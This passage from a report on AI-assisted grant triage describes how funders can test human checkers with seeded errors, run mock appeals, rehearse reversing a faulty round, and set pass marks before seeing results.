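The "la Caixa" Foundation's shadow run in 2022 covered both the AI flags and the checkers, but the foundation had no appeal to test.

Stanford Impact Labs ran a similar test in its 2025–26 cycle but showed the AI reports to key decision makers before they had settled the final shortlist. This let it check whether the reports added anything useful, and they did include points about borderline proposals that reviewers had not flagged. But human decisions made after that were no longer independent of the AI system, so it was not a pure shadow run. A funder can keep the human shortlist independent and still learn whether the reports are useful by recording the shortlist before opening them.

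The funder could also test how appeals start by writing the rejection letters it would have sent if the system had been in use. Once the real results are out, it could show each consenting applicant her letter and ask whether she would have appealed, and on what ground. If the system wrongly rejects 5% of the applications it removes, only about 10 of 200 letters would be for wrong rejections, which is too few to learn much from. The funder could get more evidence by putting a false statement in some of the letters, for example that the application contained no pilot data. Participants would have to agree beforehand to receive a letter that might contain a mistake.

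The results would show whether the funder's letters give applicants enough information to spot an error. If only a third of the chemists who are wrongly told they have no pilot data notice the mistake, a better appeal committee won't help the other two-thirds. The answers about appealing would be less reliable, because it is easier to say yes in a survey than to write an appeal. The funder should treat them as an upper limit on how many applicants would appeal.

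### Seeded errors for the checkers

A seeded error is a mistake deliberately placed in a test. Airports test security staff this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Medical journals have also tried it. In a trial published by Sara Schroter and colleagues in 2008, reviewers found on average about three of the nine major errors planted in a paper. Thorne and colleagues planted flaws in grant applications to test a language model, but no funder appears to have published a test of triage checkers that used seeded errors. The closest is the "la Caixa" trial, which included a few unflagged applications in the checkers' pile.

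For triage, the obvious error to plant is a false recommendation to reject a strong application. Old applications that reviewers rated highly but the funder could not afford work well for this, because checkers won't recognise them from the list of winners. The organisers can also plant narrower mistakes, such as a statement that a project has no control group when page six of the application describes one. Someone outside the programme should keep the list of planted errors and make sure none affects a real applicant.

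Suppose the funder plants 60 errors and the checkers find 54. The detection rate is 90%, but a different set of 60 errors might have given a somewhat different rate. The Wilson score interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of about 80% to 95%. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the checkers would probably miss between one and five errors in a round with 25 wrong rejections. The funder would need to plant roughly 140 errors to narrow the range to about five points either side of 90%.

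The overall rate of 90% can also hide a much lower rate for one type of error. If the 60 errors were of five types, with 12 of each, all six misses might belong to the same type. The checkers would then have found only half of the errors of that type, with a 95% range of 25% to 75%. If those errors involved unconventional projects, the overall rate would be a poor guide to how well the procedure works for such projects.

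A ninety per cent detection rate would be surprisingly good given how much the journal reviewers missed, so the funder should check that the seeded errors weren't too obvious. It could also show checkers the AI recommendation for a random half of the seeded files. If they found far more errors without it, the difference would be a direct measure of automation bias.

The test files should contain errors at about the same rate as real triage, where perhaps one rejection in 20 is wrong, because checkers who find a mistake in every third file will stay more alert than they would in practice. At that rate, 60 seeded errors require 1,200 files, which a smaller funder could spread over several rounds. The files also have to include correct rejections so that the funder can count how many of those the checkers restore, since a checker who restored everything would find all 60 errors.

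Such a test could be too expensive for a small funder. If $3,000 covers 70 letters of interest, Stanford Impact Labs' usual process costs about $43 per letter. At that price, reading 60 seeded files would cost nearly $2,600, almost all of the $2,800 that the AI system could save in a year. Several small funders could share one set of seeded applications, although the results would apply fully only to those that used the same system and similar checkers.

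### Mock appeals before the real authority

Funders would learn very little about how well appeals work just by watching a live trial, because applicants so rarely appeal. If 1,000 applicants appealed at the European Research Council's rate, they would file 10 to 14 appeals, and at the council's success rate most likely none would succeed. At NSF's rate, they would probably file no formal appeals.

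The funder can test the correction procedure with mock appeals. It takes decisions from a retrospective trial or shadow run, writes appeals against them, and sends these to the people who would hear real ones. Some of the appeals describe a real or planted error and the rest do not. The people hearing them should know that they are taking part in a test, but not which appeals are sound. They should also have to obtain the evidence themselves, by asking for the text the system received, the model version, the threshold and the checker's notes. If staff can't produce these for a decision made six months earlier, many real appeals would fail for the same reason.

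Estonia is unusually well placed to do this because its trial already involves project leaders who agreed to take part. Some of them might be willing to write an appeal against the AI assessment of their own project. An experienced administrative lawyer could then try to decide whether the assessment contained an error of judgement, which would give Moora a practical answer. If the lawyer couldn't decide even ten such cases from the available records, the council would have good reason not to let the system influence real awards.

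The funder has to count both the sound appeals that the authority rejects and the unsound ones that it upholds. Suppose the authority hears 40 mock appeals and upholds 16 of the 20 sound ones and 2 of the 20 unsound ones. In the earlier example, where 10% of all 500 rejected applicants appeal, an average of 2.5 appeals are sound and 47.5 are not. At the same rates, the authority would correctly reverse two rejections and wrongly reverse almost five, despite doing well in the test.

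The estimate of five is very uncertain, because two out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 30%, or between 1 and 14 wrongful reversals. A funder that wants a better estimate should test more unsound appeals than sound ones, as real appellants would probably submit.

That many wrongful reversals at triage would only add a few full reviews. After the awards, the same number could take money from better projects, so the authority would need to make far fewer mistakes.

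### Rehearsing the reversal of a whole round

CRANE had to work out how to reassess an entire call after Times Higher Education reported the backlash. A funder can practise this beforehand, as hospitals and airports rehearse emergencies.

The organisers could simulate an AI system that can't read text inside tables. During a shadow run, they would remove the tables from some applications before the system read them and keep a sealed list of which ones. They would later tell staff, without warning, that one appeal had revealed the fault. Staff would then have to stop further rejections, find every affected application, arrange new reviews, work out a new ranking, and draft letters to the applicants.

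The search is likely to go wrong first. If the sealed list contains 60 rejected applications and staff find only 45, the other 15 applicants would never have learned about the fault. At three reviews per application, all 60 would need 180 reviews. If experts declined 40% of requests, as they did when panel chairs at the Russian Science Foundation sent them by hand, staff would have to send 300 invitations. The funder could test recruitment by asking a sample of reviewers whether they would be free next month. This would also show whether its fallback could replace the AI system for the rest of the round.

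The finance office should take part in the test under its normal rules. Suppose 20 of the 60 applications deserve awards, but the reserve covers only two. The office has to name the budget that would pay for the other 18, check whether the money can be carried into the next financial year, and find someone with the authority to approve it. It does not need to transfer any money. Even a written refusal would be very useful, because the funder could then enlarge the reserve, postpone the awards until the appeal deadline had passed, or decide that it could not afford to use the system.

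If software may also flag active grants for cancellation, the rehearsal should include restoring cancelled grants. The funder could ask five grant holders what they would need to restart after a three-month interruption. The NEH grantees' experience suggests they will need new staff and more time, which reinstating the old budget alone would not provide.

### What the handbook and the law require

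Newman-Griffis and colleagues give the most detailed advice on testing written for research funders. They recommend starting with a small pilot, expanding it gradually, and regularly comparing a sample of results with ordinary human assessment. In proposal screening, that comparison should check whether the system unfairly ranks important but unconventional research too low. For live calls, they suggest a randomised trial in which some applications are prioritised manually and others semi-automatically, with people overseeing every decision. The trial would compare the final awards and measure the time saved.

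The handbook also proposes letting staff report AI mistakes as they happen. A funder could extend this to applicants, who know their own applications best.

The handbook ends with ten recommendations. Funders should:

- build on their existing values and policies
- let a central AI team work closely with the rest of the organisation
- decide case by case whether to use, buy or build a system
- adapt every system to their own circumstances
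- develop their own tools for transparency, such as standard descriptions of models and data
- keep people involved in decisions
- set up a dedicated body to oversee AI
- agree on what responsible AI means for them
- plan for today's technology, without relying on promises about the future
- start from a problem that needs solving

None of the ten deals with appeals, although the handbook mentions elsewhere that European law calls for a right to challenge automated decisions. The oversight body could require the funder to test its correction procedure before the system is approved. It would need to know what counts as a pass, and Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe when a system is "good enough" as an open question that each funder has to answer for itself.

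US and Canadian rules require some testing. Under memorandum M-25-21, a US federal agency must test a high-impact AI system before using it, in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. If the supplier won't reveal the model, the agency can submit test cases and study the output. The agency must also write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. But the memorandum doesn't require agencies to test their appeal process before launch.

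Canada's directive requires departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before a system goes into use, and to test the system's data for unintended bias. At the top three of the four impact levels, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish at least a summary of their findings. At the top two levels, the department also needs a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable. That comes close to requiring the fallback a research funder would need, but a department could comply with a written plan that nobody had tried.

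### Measures to fix beforehand

The funder should set its pass marks before it sees any results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a system will find reasons to accept a score of 70%. The figures below are suggestions for a triage system, and a funder with different stakes might choose others.

| Measure | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|
| Seeded errors found by checkers | At least 52 of 60, and no type of error with fewer than half found |
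| Sound mock appeals upheld | At least 80% |
| Wrongful reversals | No more than 10% of unsound appeals at triage, and far fewer after the awards |
| Time from appeal to remedy | 14 days at triage, so that a restored application can still join the competition |
| Applications found after a shared fault | Every one on the sealed list |
| Money | A named budget, and written approval to use it for late awards |

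The requirement to find 52 errors comes from the same method as the earlier interval. If checkers find 52 of the 60 errors, the lower end of the 95% range is about 76%, so the funder can be fairly confident that they catch at least three errors in four. Checkers whose true rate was exactly 75% would have about a 2% chance of passing.

That protection weakens if the funder repeats the test until the checkers pass. The same checkers would have about a 10% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even if they had learned nothing. The funder should change something before each new attempt, use fresh seeds, and publish the failures along with the pass.

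The funder also has to decide in advance what it will do if a test fails. If checkers miss too many errors, the system shouldn't reject anyone, but staff could still use it to suggest reviewers or find similar proposals. If the appeal takes 40 days, the funder could move the award date or send every appellant's application to review while the appeal continues. If the funder can't find the money for corrections, it should delay the launch, because it couldn't correct a large error even after admitting it.

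Some conditions for stopping the system apply only once it is in use, such as the pause after five successful appeals, or after one that reveals a shared fault. The funder can still rehearse these on an ordinary working day by sending a mock fault report to the person with the power to stop the system and timing how long the rejections take to stop.
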